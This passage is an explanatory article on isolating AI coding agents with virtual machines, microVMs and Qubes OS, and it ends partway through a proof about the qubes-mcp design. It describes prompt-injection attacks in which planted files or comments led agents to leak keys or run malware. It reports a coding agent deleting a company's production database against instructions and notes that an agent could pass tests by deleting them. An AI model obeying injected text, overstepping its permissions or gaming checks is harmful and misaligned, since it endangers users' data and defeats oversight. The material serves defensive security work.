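# Confining autonomous AI agents with hypervisor-enforced compartments: what isolation limits and what it leaves open

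## AI agents, virtual machines and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, running commands and acting on the results. People use agents to write software, configure computers and manage email and calendars, often with access to the files, passwords and network connection of whoever started them. An operator can limit the damage an agent can do by running it inside a compartment, which is one or more virtual machines (simulated computers) set aside for it, with a short list of permitted connections. The hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, then limits what the agent can reach, however the agent behaves. The ideas behind this approach date from the early 1970s, and people disagree about whether they are enough for agents.

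### An agent on a working computer

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to repair a software project that no longer passes its tests, and she runs the agent on her own laptop. Besides the project, the laptop holds her saved passwords, the keys that sign her in to the company's servers and her tax returns, and it has an open network connection. The repair requires only the project's files, the test program and perhaps a download or two from a public code library. But a coding agent inherits the developer's privileges, as Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, so it can reach all the rest too.

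*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system runs. A program around the model, called the agent runtime, assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The runtime gives this list to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the list and gives the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit. On the laptop, the agent might list the project's folders, run the tests, read an error message, change a line and run the tests again.

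An analyst can inspect an ordinary program before it runs. The maker of a phone app, for example, chooses its permissions from a fixed set, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that with an agent "there is no fixed program to analyze", because the agent in effect composes many small programs as it works, from an everyday-language request that often leaves much unsaid. Many agents can also load "skills", which are written descriptions of how to do a job, but Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

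The surrounding text is harder to deal with because error messages, source files, web pages and documentation all end up in the same list as the developer's request. Prompt injection occurs when the agent follows text in this material as if it were an instruction. For example, a comment in a project file might contain an instruction to copy the developer's keys to an outside address, and the model receives both the comment and her request as text. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used general-purpose agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context.

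Christodorescu and colleagues explain that agents cannot simply ignore instructions from everyone but the user, because they need some of those instructions to do their work. Tool documentation has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could never learn to use the tool. An agent summarising a bug report may find that the bug depends on another one and sensibly summarise both. The researchers distinguish a harmful injection from a useful adjustment by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents cannot reliably establish where text came from. The researchers compare the problem to that of web browsers, which also load code from strangers but run it behind restrictions that engineers built for the purpose.

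Attackers are already targeting coding agents. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security, a company that sells protection for such agents, found a planted text file on a customer's computer, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. In the company's own tests, OpenAI's Codex obeyed the file in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malicious program. A different file, which the company's researchers wrote for Anthropic's Claude Code, worked about half the time. These are a vendor's figures for two different attacks, so they are a poor guide to which product is safer, but both attacks often worked. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Mozilla's 0DIN, a bug-hunting programme for AI systems, demonstrated that an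 apparently clean software project could expose Claude Code to prompt injection and put credentials at risk.

### Virtual machines, hypervisors and containers

A virtual machine, or guest, is a simulated computer with its own operating system and its own allotment of processor time, memory and storage. It runs on a physical computer called the host. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that the hypervisor's primary function is to isolate the guests' operating systems from one another while controlling what they share. The hypervisor handles access to the processor and memory directly, but relies on supporting software for disks, network cards and other devices. It also controls which guest may use which device. Some hypervisors run directly on the hardware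 and others on top of a conventional operating system.

A container is lighter than a virtual machine. It is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel. The host's kernel supplies operating-system functions to all the applications in containers, but each application can see only itself, as Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*.

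The developer could therefore create a guest, copy the project into it and run the agent there. Her passwords and tax returns stay on the host. If a comment in the source code contains an instruction to collect passwords, the agent will find none in the guest, even if it follows the instruction.

### Three principles and a reference monitor

The reasoning behind that arrangement predates AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computers shared by several people or programs. They offered these as warnings rather than absolute rules, on the grounds that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Three of the eight matter most for confining agents.

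The principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it is useful even when nobody is attacking the system. It also leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege.

Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the requester's authority may have changed since.

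With fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until somebody grants it. The argument for them is that they make mistakes easier to notice. If the developer builds a guest and forgets to permit the connection to the public code library, the repair stalls and she finds out within minutes. If she instead runs the agent directly on the laptop with a list of forbidden folders, and forgets to list the folder with the keys in it, she sees no sign of the mistake until the agent opens that folder.

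Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to the programs of 1975, because the rights an agent needs depend on its task, and the task keeps changing. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a project on GitLab, a site for hosting code. The agent should be able to open that page and write in the comment box, but have no other access to the user's account. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different rights. The operator can clear the agent's context and work out a fresh policy, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If the agent keeps its context instead, the new policy has to come from a conversation that already contains untrusted text. An operator who wants to avoid both options will probably grant, at the start, every right the whole job might need, which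 is more than least privilege allows.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the standard account of how to enforce access rules. It reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how users with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel based its answer on the reference monitor, the idea that the system checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of authorised types of reference. The list can be pictured as a table in which each row is a subject (a user or program), each column is an object (such as a file or device), and each cell contains the permitted operations, such as read or write.

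The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- It must always be invoked. If the checks lapse for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the mechanism can grant itself anything.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing that are demonstrably complete. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases.

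Anderson describes a real system that fell short, a Honeywell computer of the time. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program called on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended. The supervisor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. The panel proposed exploring alternatives, including a small security kernel underneath a set of virtual machines, each with an operating system of its user's choice. Modern hypervisors follow recognisably the same plan, but they are not necessarily small enough to pass the third test.

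Christodorescu and colleagues argue against relying on the language model to do the checking itself, even with careful instructions about what to refuse. The model would then be part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. The parts of that base have traditionally been deterministic, whereas a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. If a monitor refuses correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. They suspect that a provable defence that depends on a model may be impossible. This makes it appealing to put the check outside the model, where it can work the same way whatever the model has read.

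### Permitted scope and intended scope

A reference monitor decides whether a program may perform a particular action. It assumes that the system has correctly identified the user on whose behalf the program runs, and Anderson lists this identification among the matters that the concept does not cover. Prompt injection creates a problem even when the identification is correct, because the agent runs on the developer's behalf but its request reflects someone else's intent.

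Saltzer and Schroeder define an unauthorized use as one that goes against the desire of the person who controls the information, and "possibly even" against the constraints that the system is supposed to enforce. The same distinction between desire and constraint applies to an agent. Its permitted scope is everything the technical controls allow it to do, while its intended scope is what the operator meant it to do, which may be much narrower.

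Suppose the developer's guest contains a copy of the project, a connection to the public code library and a key for uploading finished work to the company's repository. She has asked for a project that passes its tests. The agent can make the tests pass by deleting the ones that fail. It can also use the upload key to overwrite a colleague's work, or install a malicious package because a planted comment recommended it. She wanted none of these things, but the hypervisor boundary enforces only the permitted scope, and all of them fall within it. At the level of the hypervisor, they are writes to a disk that the guest is entitled to use and traffic on a connection that the operator opened.

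An agent's permissions can exceed its instructions even without an attacker. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS, despite explicit instructions against destructive actions. If the account is right, the instructions prohibited the deletion but no technical control prevented it. Attackers exploit the same gap. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, a researcher at the security vendor Ox Security said, "The agent already has the permissions it needs." The company had analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the agent skills it flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (corrupted tools or tool descriptions that misdirect an agent), and none ran code on installation.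 These figures cover only the flagged skills and do not measure how common such skills are overall.

An operator can bring the permitted scope closer to the intended one, for example by issuing an upload key that can only propose changes for a colleague to accept. But she has to express her intent as folders, network addresses and keys, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people who must translate their protection needs into "a radically different specification language" will make errors. Some intentions cannot be expressed this way, such as letting an agent correct a faulty test but not remove the checks from a sound one, because both edits require permission to write to the same file.

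### Three positions and four disputed questions

People who want to make agents safe to use emphasize different controls. Some would limit the agent's reach by confining it to a compartment and letting it act freely inside. Others rely on per-action approval, in which a person accepts or refuses each proposed action before it runs. A third group would control data and delegated authority by tracking where information came from and where it may go, and by restricting the rights an agent exercises on somebody's behalf.

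All three positions have precursors in the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. "Complete isolation" separates parties into compartments with no flow of information or control between them. A "prescript" is a rule that must be followed before access and that makes room for human judgment. "Confinement" lets a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release them. The paper illustrates this last concern with a tax adviser who may see a client's income but must not pass it on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. The positions are compatible, and Christodorescu and colleagues treat isolation and approvals as layers of one defence. The disagreement is over which of them can still protect the system when another fails, and it depends on four questions of fact.

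One open question is whether a capable agent could escape from the guest to the developer's host, where it could reach her passwords. Another is whether permitted connections extend the agent's reach beyond the guest. The upload key, for example, lets it put files in a company repository, where other machines may run them. Requiring approval helps only if reviewers catch harmful requests, which is uncertain when the developer is reading her fortieth request of the afternoon and the previous thirty-nine were fine. It is also unclear how much harm an agent can do within its permissions. Even with no way out of its guest and no outside connections, it can return a project that passes every test but contains a flaw, which the developer then installs on the company's servers herself.

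## The case for limiting an agent's reach with a hypervisor

Supporters of compartments expect an agent to eventually make a serious mistake or follow an attacker's instructions. They would rather limit the damage beforehand than rely on someone to predict the failure or catch it in time. Several of them sell sandboxes (restricted environments for running untrusted programs), so it helps to judge their reasoning separately from their product claims.

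### Planning for a hijacked agent

Qubes OS, the most developed version of this idea, is older than AI agents. It is a desktop operating system that runs its user's programs in separate virtual machines, called qubes, or "domains" in older documents. In *Qubes OS Architecture*, Rutkowska and Wojtczuk (2010) wrote that they did not expect anyone to be able to patch every bug or detect all malicious software in the foreseeable future. They therefore designed the system so that an attacker who takes over one virtual machine should gain nothing in the others.

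Their example user keeps one virtual machine for casual browsing, which holds nothing sensitive, another for her bank and another for work. Programs that depend on the same secret can share a machine, because an attacker who takes over any one of them already has the secret. Separating two shopping sites that hold the same credit card number would therefore achieve little, but a consultant with two client companies might want a machine for each. A developer could divide her agents' work in the same way, with one compartment for each project that has its own keys.

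*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) applies this thinking to coding agents. Prasakis designed his sandbox for Mac computers on the assumption that the agent is the adversary and has full privileges inside the sandbox. The design is the same whether a planted instruction turned the agent hostile or the model hallucinated something dangerous. This is an advantage over defences that look for attacks, because the operator does not need to know in advance what will go wrong.

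In January, Docker (2026), which sells container software, moved its agent sandbox to microVMs, virtual machines with very few simulated devices. The company wanted agents to work unattended in an environment with clear boundaries, "not a stream of permission prompts". In April, Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) added that the operator should define file access, network rules and secrets before the agent starts: "An LLM deciding its own security boundaries is not a security model." Both are product announcements, but the argument matches Christodorescu and colleagues' case for keeping the model out of the trusted computing base.

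*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), names indirect prompt injection as the main threat. It also warns that developers who have to approve actions repeatedly may stop reading what they approve. The red team recommends enforcing limits in the operating system because an agent's own software can inspect a command before it runs, but can't see or control what happens once that command starts another program. Operating system restrictions apply to every process, however it started.

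However, NVIDIA's red team requires limits on an agent's reach without requiring a hypervisor. Its mandatory controls block network connections to arbitrary sites, writing outside the project folder, and changes to configuration files. It recommends virtualization as a second line of defence, in case the kernel has flaws.

The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) makes a broader case for isolation. It traces prompt injection, tool misuse and the poisoning of an agent's memory to the same underlying cause, a lack of separation between parts of the system. It distinguishes five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution environment, one agent and another, and the system and its surroundings. A hypervisor applies most directly to the boundary between the agent and the environment where its commands run, so it can provide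 only part of the separation the survey calls for.

### How the hardware confines a guest

The model usually runs outside the guest. In the hosted services that *Tide* (2026) describes, the guest contains the agent runtime, the project files and any programs that the tools start, so the agent's commands run on the guest's kernel. The runtime contacts the model over a network connection.

Processors with virtualization support, such as Intel's VT-x, have a separate mode for guests. In this mode, the guest's kernel has its usual authority over the guest's programs, and most instructions run directly on the processor. The hypervisor specifies in advance which operations the guest may not complete alone, such as changing certain control registers. When the guest attempts one of them, the processor suspends it and transfers control to the hypervisor, which is called a VM exit. The hypervisor then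 carries out a safe equivalent, returns an error or shuts the guest down. Software in the guest cannot skip this step because the processor triggers it, so the design meets Anderson's requirement that the check must always be invoked.

Access to memory depends on two translations. An ordinary program uses virtual addresses, and the kernel keeps page tables that translate them into physical addresses, one page (usually 4 kilobytes) at a time. In a guest, this produces only a guest-physical address, which is a location in the memory that the guest appears to have. The processor then looks up that address in another set of tables to find the real location:

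virtual address → guest-physical address → host-physical address

The guest's kernel controls the left-hand arrow and the hypervisor controls the right-hand one.

Devices need a separate check because a network card or graphics processor can read and write memory directly, bypassing the processor's tables. An IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) translates the addresses that a device uses, using tables that the hypervisor also controls. This matters when a guest has a physical device to itself. In the test network for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), for example, 5 of the 33 target virtual machines had direct use of a graphics processor, and the researchers relied on an IOMMU to isolate it. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk used the same kind of hardware to give the network card its own virtual machine. An attacker who exploits a faulty wireless driver then controls that machine,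 but not the ones with the user's files.

Most guests have no physical devices but still need a disk and a network. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, provides virtual ones. An emulated device imitates real hardware, while a paravirtual device uses a simpler interface designed for virtual machines. To save a file to a paravirtual disk, the guest's kernel writes a request into memory that the monitor can also read, then notifies the monitor. The monitor reads the request and writes the data to a disk image on the host. Because the monitor has to interpret data from a guest that may be hostile, each extra device gives an attacker more code to probe.

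*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that Amazon built to run small jobs for many customers on shared servers. The monitor offers a network card, disks, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, whereas QEMU, a widely used general-purpose emulator, supports more than 40 devices. Firecracker also gives the guest a raw disk rather than a shared folder, so most of the large amount of code that file systems require runs in the guest's kernel instead of the host's. Docker's sandbox shares the developer's project folder with the guest, which is more convenient but requires file-sharing code on the host that Firecracker's designers chose to leave out.

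### A root user tries to read the host's memory

Suppose the developer's laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory, or 4,194,304 pages, and she gives the agent's guest 4 gigabytes, or 1,048,576 pages. Her password manager is open on the host, and one of her passwords is in host page 2,500,000. An attacker has used a planted comment to take over the agent, which has root access (full administrative control) inside the guest.

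The agent can search all of the guest's memory without finding the password. As root, it can also rewrite the guest's page tables to point one of its virtual addresses at page 2,500,000. But the processor treats this as a guest-physical page number, and the guest's memory ends at page 1,048,575. The hypervisor's tables have no entry for the page, so trying to access it causes a VM exit, and the hypervisor returns an error or stops the guest.

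If the agent instead picks a number within its range, such as 900,000, the lookup succeeds and leads to the host page that the hypervisor assigned to the guest under that number. The hypervisor never assigned the guest host page 2,500,000, which holds the password, so no number the agent can write into the guest's page tables leads there.

Changing the hypervisor's tables would get around this, but they are also in host memory that no guest page maps to. A request for the virtual disk to copy the password also fails, because the monitor looks up the request's addresses within the guest's own memory. Root access does not help at any of these steps, because it gives the agent authority over the guest's kernel, which has no authority over the host.

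All this assumes that the processor works correctly, the hypervisor has filled in its tables properly and the monitor checks each request. The protection also covers only direct access. Rutkowska (2014) acknowledges in *Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation* that a program in one virtual machine may be able to infer facts about another from that machine's effects on shared hardware, such as the processor's cache.

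Some products rely on this argument so fully that they deliberately give the agent root access. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes how its author found an agent running as root inside a sandbox and at first thought it was a mistake. He came to accept it because an agent has to install packages and build software, and the sandbox boundary limits what its actions can affect.

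### What the agent can reach and what the operator has to trust

Products that all go by the name of sandbox can leave very different amounts of code between the agent and the host.

| Arrangement | Code the agent can reach | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, except for functions that the operator blocks | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and makes limited requests to the host's kernel | The substitute kernel, with the filtered host kernel behind it |
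| Firecracker microVM | KVM (the hypervisor inside Linux) and a handful of simulated devices | The processor, the host's Linux kernel with KVM, and Firecracker |
| Full virtual machine with QEMU and KVM | KVM and whichever of QEMU's many devices the operator enables | The processor, the host's Linux kernel with KVM, and QEMU |
| Xen in Qubes OS | The Xen hypervisor and a few services in dom0, the administrative domain | The processor, Xen and dom0 |

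An operator can make a container safer by blocking system calls, a program's requests to the kernel, but software that needs a blocked call stops working. Agache and colleagues report that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, and cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224. An agent that installs whatever a project requires is probably closer to the larger number. A virtual machine largely avoids this trade-off, because the guest's own kernel can offer every system call without exposing the host's kernel.

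Another reason Docker gives for rejecting containers is that coding agents often need to build and run containers themselves, and doing this inside another container requires elevated privileges that weaken the isolation. Docker also rejected ordinary virtual machines because they start slowly. It rejected the lightweight isolates that browsers use to separate code because an agent cannot install system packages in them. In its January announcement, Docker said it knew of no other sandbox that let coding agents run containers while keeping them isolated from the host.

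MicroVMs are not the only way to give an agent its own Docker. By April 2026, gVisor developers Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, had run three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes and let one of them run code through a copy of Docker that was itself inside gVisor. An agent with root access in such a sandbox does not have root access to the host. The demonstration showed compatibility but did not test security. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a competing design, points to compatibility and performance problems when gVisor runs build tools that depend on unusual details of system calls.

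The virtual machines differ mainly in how much code the operator has to trust. Agache and colleagues put QEMU at more than 1.4 million lines, KVM at another 120,000 and Firecracker at about 50,000. Replacing QEMU with Firecracker shrinks the monitor by 96%, but Firecracker and KVM still total about 170,000 lines, before counting the rest of the host's kernel. The supervisor that Anderson judged far too large to verify was broadly similar in size, though he counted instructions rather than lines. On these figures, even a microVM is much too large to check completely.

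Firecracker's designers also planned for a failure of the monitor itself. Before the guest starts, a wrapper called the jailer restricts the Firecracker process to 24 system calls and the few files it needs. An attacker who took over that process would still have to escape those restrictions.

Rutkowska and Wojtczuk chose Xen for Qubes because they wanted a hypervisor that a person could audit. Xen is a small separate program, whereas KVM uses the host's Linux kernel as the hypervisor, and they found it hard to tell which parts of that kernel handle requests from guests. They also objected that KVM guests depended on the QEMU emulator, which ran on the host behind ordinary Linux protections, while Xen could run the emulator in a separate virtual machine. That 2010 objection no longer applies to every KVM system, because Firecracker runs on KVM without QEMU. The objection about the Linux kernel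 still applies, and Firecracker's designers concede that relying on Linux gives them a larger trusted computing base.

Xen also concentrates trust in Dom0 and the hypervisor. Dom0 can read and change the memory of every other virtual machine, so Qubes gives it no network connection and strictly limits how other machines can contact it. A single bug in the hypervisor can compromise the whole system. Rutkowska and Wojtczuk doubted that anyone would soon prove a hypervisor correct on ordinary PC hardware, so they settled for keeping it small and reviewing it by hand.

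Rutkowska later argued that virtual machines do little good unless they also simplify what passes between them. A virtual machine that contains the network card has to run complicated wireless software, but the machines behind it do not, because they exchange data with it through shared memory. An attacker who controls the network machine therefore has much less code to attack next. By the same standard, an agent's compartment loses part of the benefit of separation if it shares folders, the clipboard and several services with the host.

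Twelve of the 22 sandboxes that Prasakis lists give the agent its own kernel, but he places the ones built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among those that rely on the operating system or a language runtime for isolation. He accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs, but declines to rank microVMs against policy-based controls such as macOS's Seatbelt, because the better choice depends on which attacks the operator expects.

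### Start-up time, memory and speed

The most detailed measurements are from 2020 and come from Amazon, which built Firecracker. Agache and colleagues tested version 0.20 on a server with 48 processor cores and 384 gigabytes of memory. They report that a microVM reaches application code in less than 125 milliseconds. Their start-up tests used guests with one virtual processor, 256 megabytes of memory, no network connection and a stripped-down kernel. The standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 milliseconds, and a network interface added about 20. A guest with a developer's usual tools will therefore take longer than 125 milliseconds to start, but *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts Firecracker's start-up in the low hundreds of milliseconds and describes that as fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

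An operator can hide the startup delay by starting some guests in advance. The number to start is the number of new guests the operator needs per second multiplied by the seconds each takes to start. If the operator needs eight new guests a second and each takes 125 milliseconds to start, that is 8 × 0.125, or one spare guest.

Memory overhead was small for Firecracker, at about 3 megabytes per guest, compared with 13 for Intel's Cloud Hypervisor and 131 for QEMU. These figures leave out the memory that the guest's own kernel and programs use. Disk and network performance suffered more:

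| Test on the 2020 server | Without virtualization | Firecracker guest |
|---|---|---|
| Small random disk reads (4 kilobytes each) | More than 340,000 per second | About 13,000 per second |
| Network traffic received, single stream | 44 gigabits per second | About 15 gigabits per second |

Firecracker handled disk requests one at a time, which explains the first result. The engineers expected to fix this, so the table shows what an early version gave up for simplicity and is a poor guide to current speeds.

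Docker's monitor is a separate product, so none of these numbers apply to it. Docker says that its sandboxes start fast and that there is "no tradeoff", but gives no measurements. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* reports timings for one job, a complete build of its author's website, which took 1 minute 44.62 seconds on the host and 1 minute 28.58 seconds in the sandbox. The boundary is unlikely to have caused the 15% speedup, which the author attributes to normal variation between runs. If so, the comparison could also have missed a slowdown of similar size. He also lost 30 minutes to a component that assumed a different memory-page size and failed at the end of the build inside the virtual machine.

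How often the operator starts a new guest matters more than any of this. *Sandlock* argues that containers and microVMs are too heavy for a single piece of Python that runs for 50 milliseconds. At 125 milliseconds, starting the virtual machine would take two and a half times as long as running the code. Sandlock is designed to start in less than 10 milliseconds by restricting an ordinary Linux process, so the agent's code still shares the host's kernel. The difference in startup time is negligible for a developer who starts one guest and uses it all afternoon.

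Running many agents at once is harder, because each needs memory for its own work. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested Firecracker on machines limited to 8, 12 and 16 gigabytes. When the system started agents without regard to available memory, only 20% to 70% of attempts succeeded. Conservative fixed settings raised this to 100%, but the work took longer than with TenonAgent's own scheduler. The researchers built that scheduler for Docker containers before moving it to Firecracker, so the shortage probably comes more from the agents' memory use than from the hypervisor. The shortage still affects hosted services, where, as *Tide* explains, agents from many customers share a machine, each with its own microVM and kernel.

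Inconvenience may be the largest drawback. Fewer than 40% of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's informal survey ran their agents in a sandbox. He drew the survey's 80 respondents from his own network, a start-up community and his university, and does not claim that they represent users in general. But the result fits Docker's warning that developers will skip a sandbox that slows them down.

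### Red Hat's test of two kinds of protection

In July 2026 Red Hat, which sells software for running containers, published *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*. The company compared a lightweight virtual machine, NVIDIA's OpenShell (which filters network traffic and restricts processes but shares the host's kernel) and a combination of the two. It tested each setup against one attack that tried to send secrets to an outside server and another that exploited a known flaw in the Linux kernel.

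| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets out over the network | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exploiting the kernel flaw | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

The article's subtitle mentions "benchmark data", but the article contains no measurements of speed or memory. It reports whether two scripted attacks succeeded, and each attack suited one product's strengths and the other's weakness. Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product and recommends combining the two, so the result suits its interests. In the network attack, the testers also ran the harmful command themselves instead of going through the language model. That is a reasonable way to test a barrier, but it doesn't show how often an agent would be fooled.

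The kernel result also needs caution because Red Hat attributes it partly to how its product supplies files to the guest, so the test does not isolate the hypervisor's effect. The test also provides little evidence about attacks on the hypervisor itself. The network result is easier to accept because it follows from the design. The operator had given the guest an unfiltered connection, and sending data over it was permitted.

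### Programs that share a compartment

Qubes OS's *Security design goals* describes a system that aims for strong isolation between domains, so that if an attacker takes over one, the others stay safe. Qubes does not try to isolate programs within the same domain. An attacker can compromise a faulty web browser in a Qubes domain as easily as on an ordinary Linux computer, but doing so does not give access to the software in the other domains.

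The same is true of the developer's guest, where a malicious package can copy the upload key as easily as it could on an unprotected laptop. She could move the key into another virtual machine, as Rutkowska does with her encryption keys. Rutkowska's email program runs separately from the keys and has to send a request whenever it needs to decrypt a message. An attacker who takes over the email program cannot copy the keys, but may still be able to send requests.

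## How an operator fixes a scope that the agent cannot widen

Moving the upload key into a separate virtual machine protects it only as long as the developer controls which machines exist and how they connect. An agent may have good reasons to take on that control. To repair her project, it might need a clean machine for testing the installer, another to run a database server, and a network between them. But an agent that can create and connect machines freely can also connect one to her employer's private network. The hypervisor would still keep that machine's memory separate, but the agent would have reached a network she never meant it to access.

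Tools that give agents this kind of control already exist. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools. *mcqemu*, for example, lets an agent launch QEMU virtual machines, manage their disk images and run commands inside them. proxxx's *MCP server* is more restrictive, offering a fixed list of 25 operations on machines on the Proxmox virtualization platform and sending the destructive ones to a person for approval. A fixed list limits which operations an agent can perform, but not necessarily which machines it can perform them on.

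### Administrative power in Qubes OS

Dom0 can create, change and delete every other qube, so an agent running there would have no limits. Qubes faced a similar problem before AI agents, when companies wanted to manage employees' computers remotely. Qubes OS's *Introducing the Qubes Admin API* explains that running management software in dom0 would let attackers use its bugs to attack the whole system. The developers instead built an interface that lets another qube send administrative requests to dom0.

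These requests travel over qrexec, the Qubes system for calls between qubes. A policy in dom0 lists which qube may make which call about which target. The target can be one named qube or every qube with a particular tag, a label that dom0 stores.

Qubes OS's *Admin API* lists dozens of calls, including ones that create and delete qubes, attach devices, change firewall rules, and add or remove tags. Others replace the policy files. An agent with permission to replace policy files could grant itself every other permission, and one that could add tags could bring any qube on the computer under the rules meant for the agent's own qubes. An operator has to withhold those calls, but some calls that look harmless can also extend the agent's reach.

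The difficulty is that some of a qube's settings refer to other qubes. Its template supplies its operating system and programs. Its network setting names the qube that carries its traffic. Its disposable setting names the qube that Qubes copies to start a disposable, a temporary qube that Qubes deletes after use. Suppose the developer lets an agent change only the settings of one test qube. The agent could set that qube's network to the qube that carries her company's VPN, an encrypted connection to the company's private network. The agent would have changed only the test qube, as the policy requires, but it could now contact the company's internal servers.

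A qrexec policy cannot prevent this by itself. It can allow or deny changes to the network setting, but it cannot restrict which values a caller may choose. The Admin API documentation lists this restriction as unfinished work and suggests that anyone who needs it write an extension.

### How qubes-mcp checks the agent's commands

*Autonomous AI agents inside a Qubes-isolated sandbox* (Schose, 2026) describes qubes-mcp, an open-source design that adds the missing checks. The agent sends its requests from an untrusted qube named mcp-control. The operator puts the tag "ai-managed" on the qubes the agent may use. Small programs in dom0, called wrappers, examine requests that would change something before passing them to the Qubes management software.

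| What the agent asks for | What the policy or the dom0 programs require |
|---|---|
| Start, stop, pause or delete a qube | The qube has the tag |
| Create or clone a qube | The new qube receives the tag as part of its creation |
| Change a template, network or disposable setting | The new value is also a tagged qube |
| Attach a disk, USB device or microphone | The devices pass only between tagged qubes |
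| Run a command as root, or copy a file between qubes | Every qube involved has the tag |
| Read a qube's settings | The qube has the tag, or the reply is "not found" |
| Add or remove a tag | Always refused |

The scope depends heavily on the last row. Only the operator, working in dom0, and the programs that create qubes can apply the tag. If creation succeeds but tagging fails, the program undoes the creation, and it checks the result before reporting success.

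Schose argued for putting these rules in dom0, where they apply even when the operator is not watching, in an exchange with another Qubes user whose agent had built a working network qube and had root access in it. That user already followed a list of sensible rules, such as denying access by default and keeping the agent to test qubes. Schose replied that the list "holds because you hold it" and would fail the day a planted instruction or a confident mistake led the agent to act without waiting for permission.

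One tagged qube acts as a router, and all the other tagged qubes send their network traffic through it. The operator chooses from dom0 whether the router sends traffic on to the computer's ordinary firewall qube, the Tor anonymity network, a VPN or nowhere. The agent has no command to change this choice. Schose had first planned a chain of several network qubes instead of a single router.

The "not found" replies address a smaller problem. A freelance developer might name her qubes after her clients, and a list of the names would tell an attacker whom she works for. If dom0 replied "access denied" for qubes that exist and "no such qube" for the rest, the agent could guess names and learn which were right. With qubes-mcp, dom0 gives the same reply whether the qube has no tag or does not exist. The server in mcp-control also converts other failures, such as a refusal by the policy, into that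 reply, but this is only a convenience for when mcp-control has not been compromised. An attacker who controls mcp-control can read the original error, so the protection depends on dom0's replies.

### Why no sequence of commands leads out

A proof by induction shows that the scope is right at the start and that no single command can make it wrong. The proof therefore covers every sequence of commands an agent could run, including those nobody has thought to test.

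Let S be the set of qubes with the tag. Write S₀ for the set when the operator starts the agent and Sₙ for the set after the agent's nth command. The claim is that two properties hold for every n:

1. Every qube in Sₙ was either in S₀ or created by the agent.
2. The template, network and disposable settings of every qube in Sₙ refer only to qubes in Sₙ, apart from the router's onward connection, which the agent cannot change.

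The operator makes both true at n = 0 by tagging the right qubes and checking their settings. We now assume they hold after n commands and consider the next one.

- If the agent starts a qube, runs a program in it or copies a file, the qubes involved are all in Sₙ. No tag or setting changes, so Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ.
- If it changes a setting, dom0 accepts only a value in Sₙ, which preserves the second property.
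- If it creates a qube q, dom0 tags q and accepts only settings that refer to Sₙ. Then Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ {q}, and both properties still hold.
- If it deletes q, then Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ without q. The second property survives provided that dom0 refuses to delete a qube that another one still refers to.
- If it tries anything else, dom0 refuses and nothing changes.

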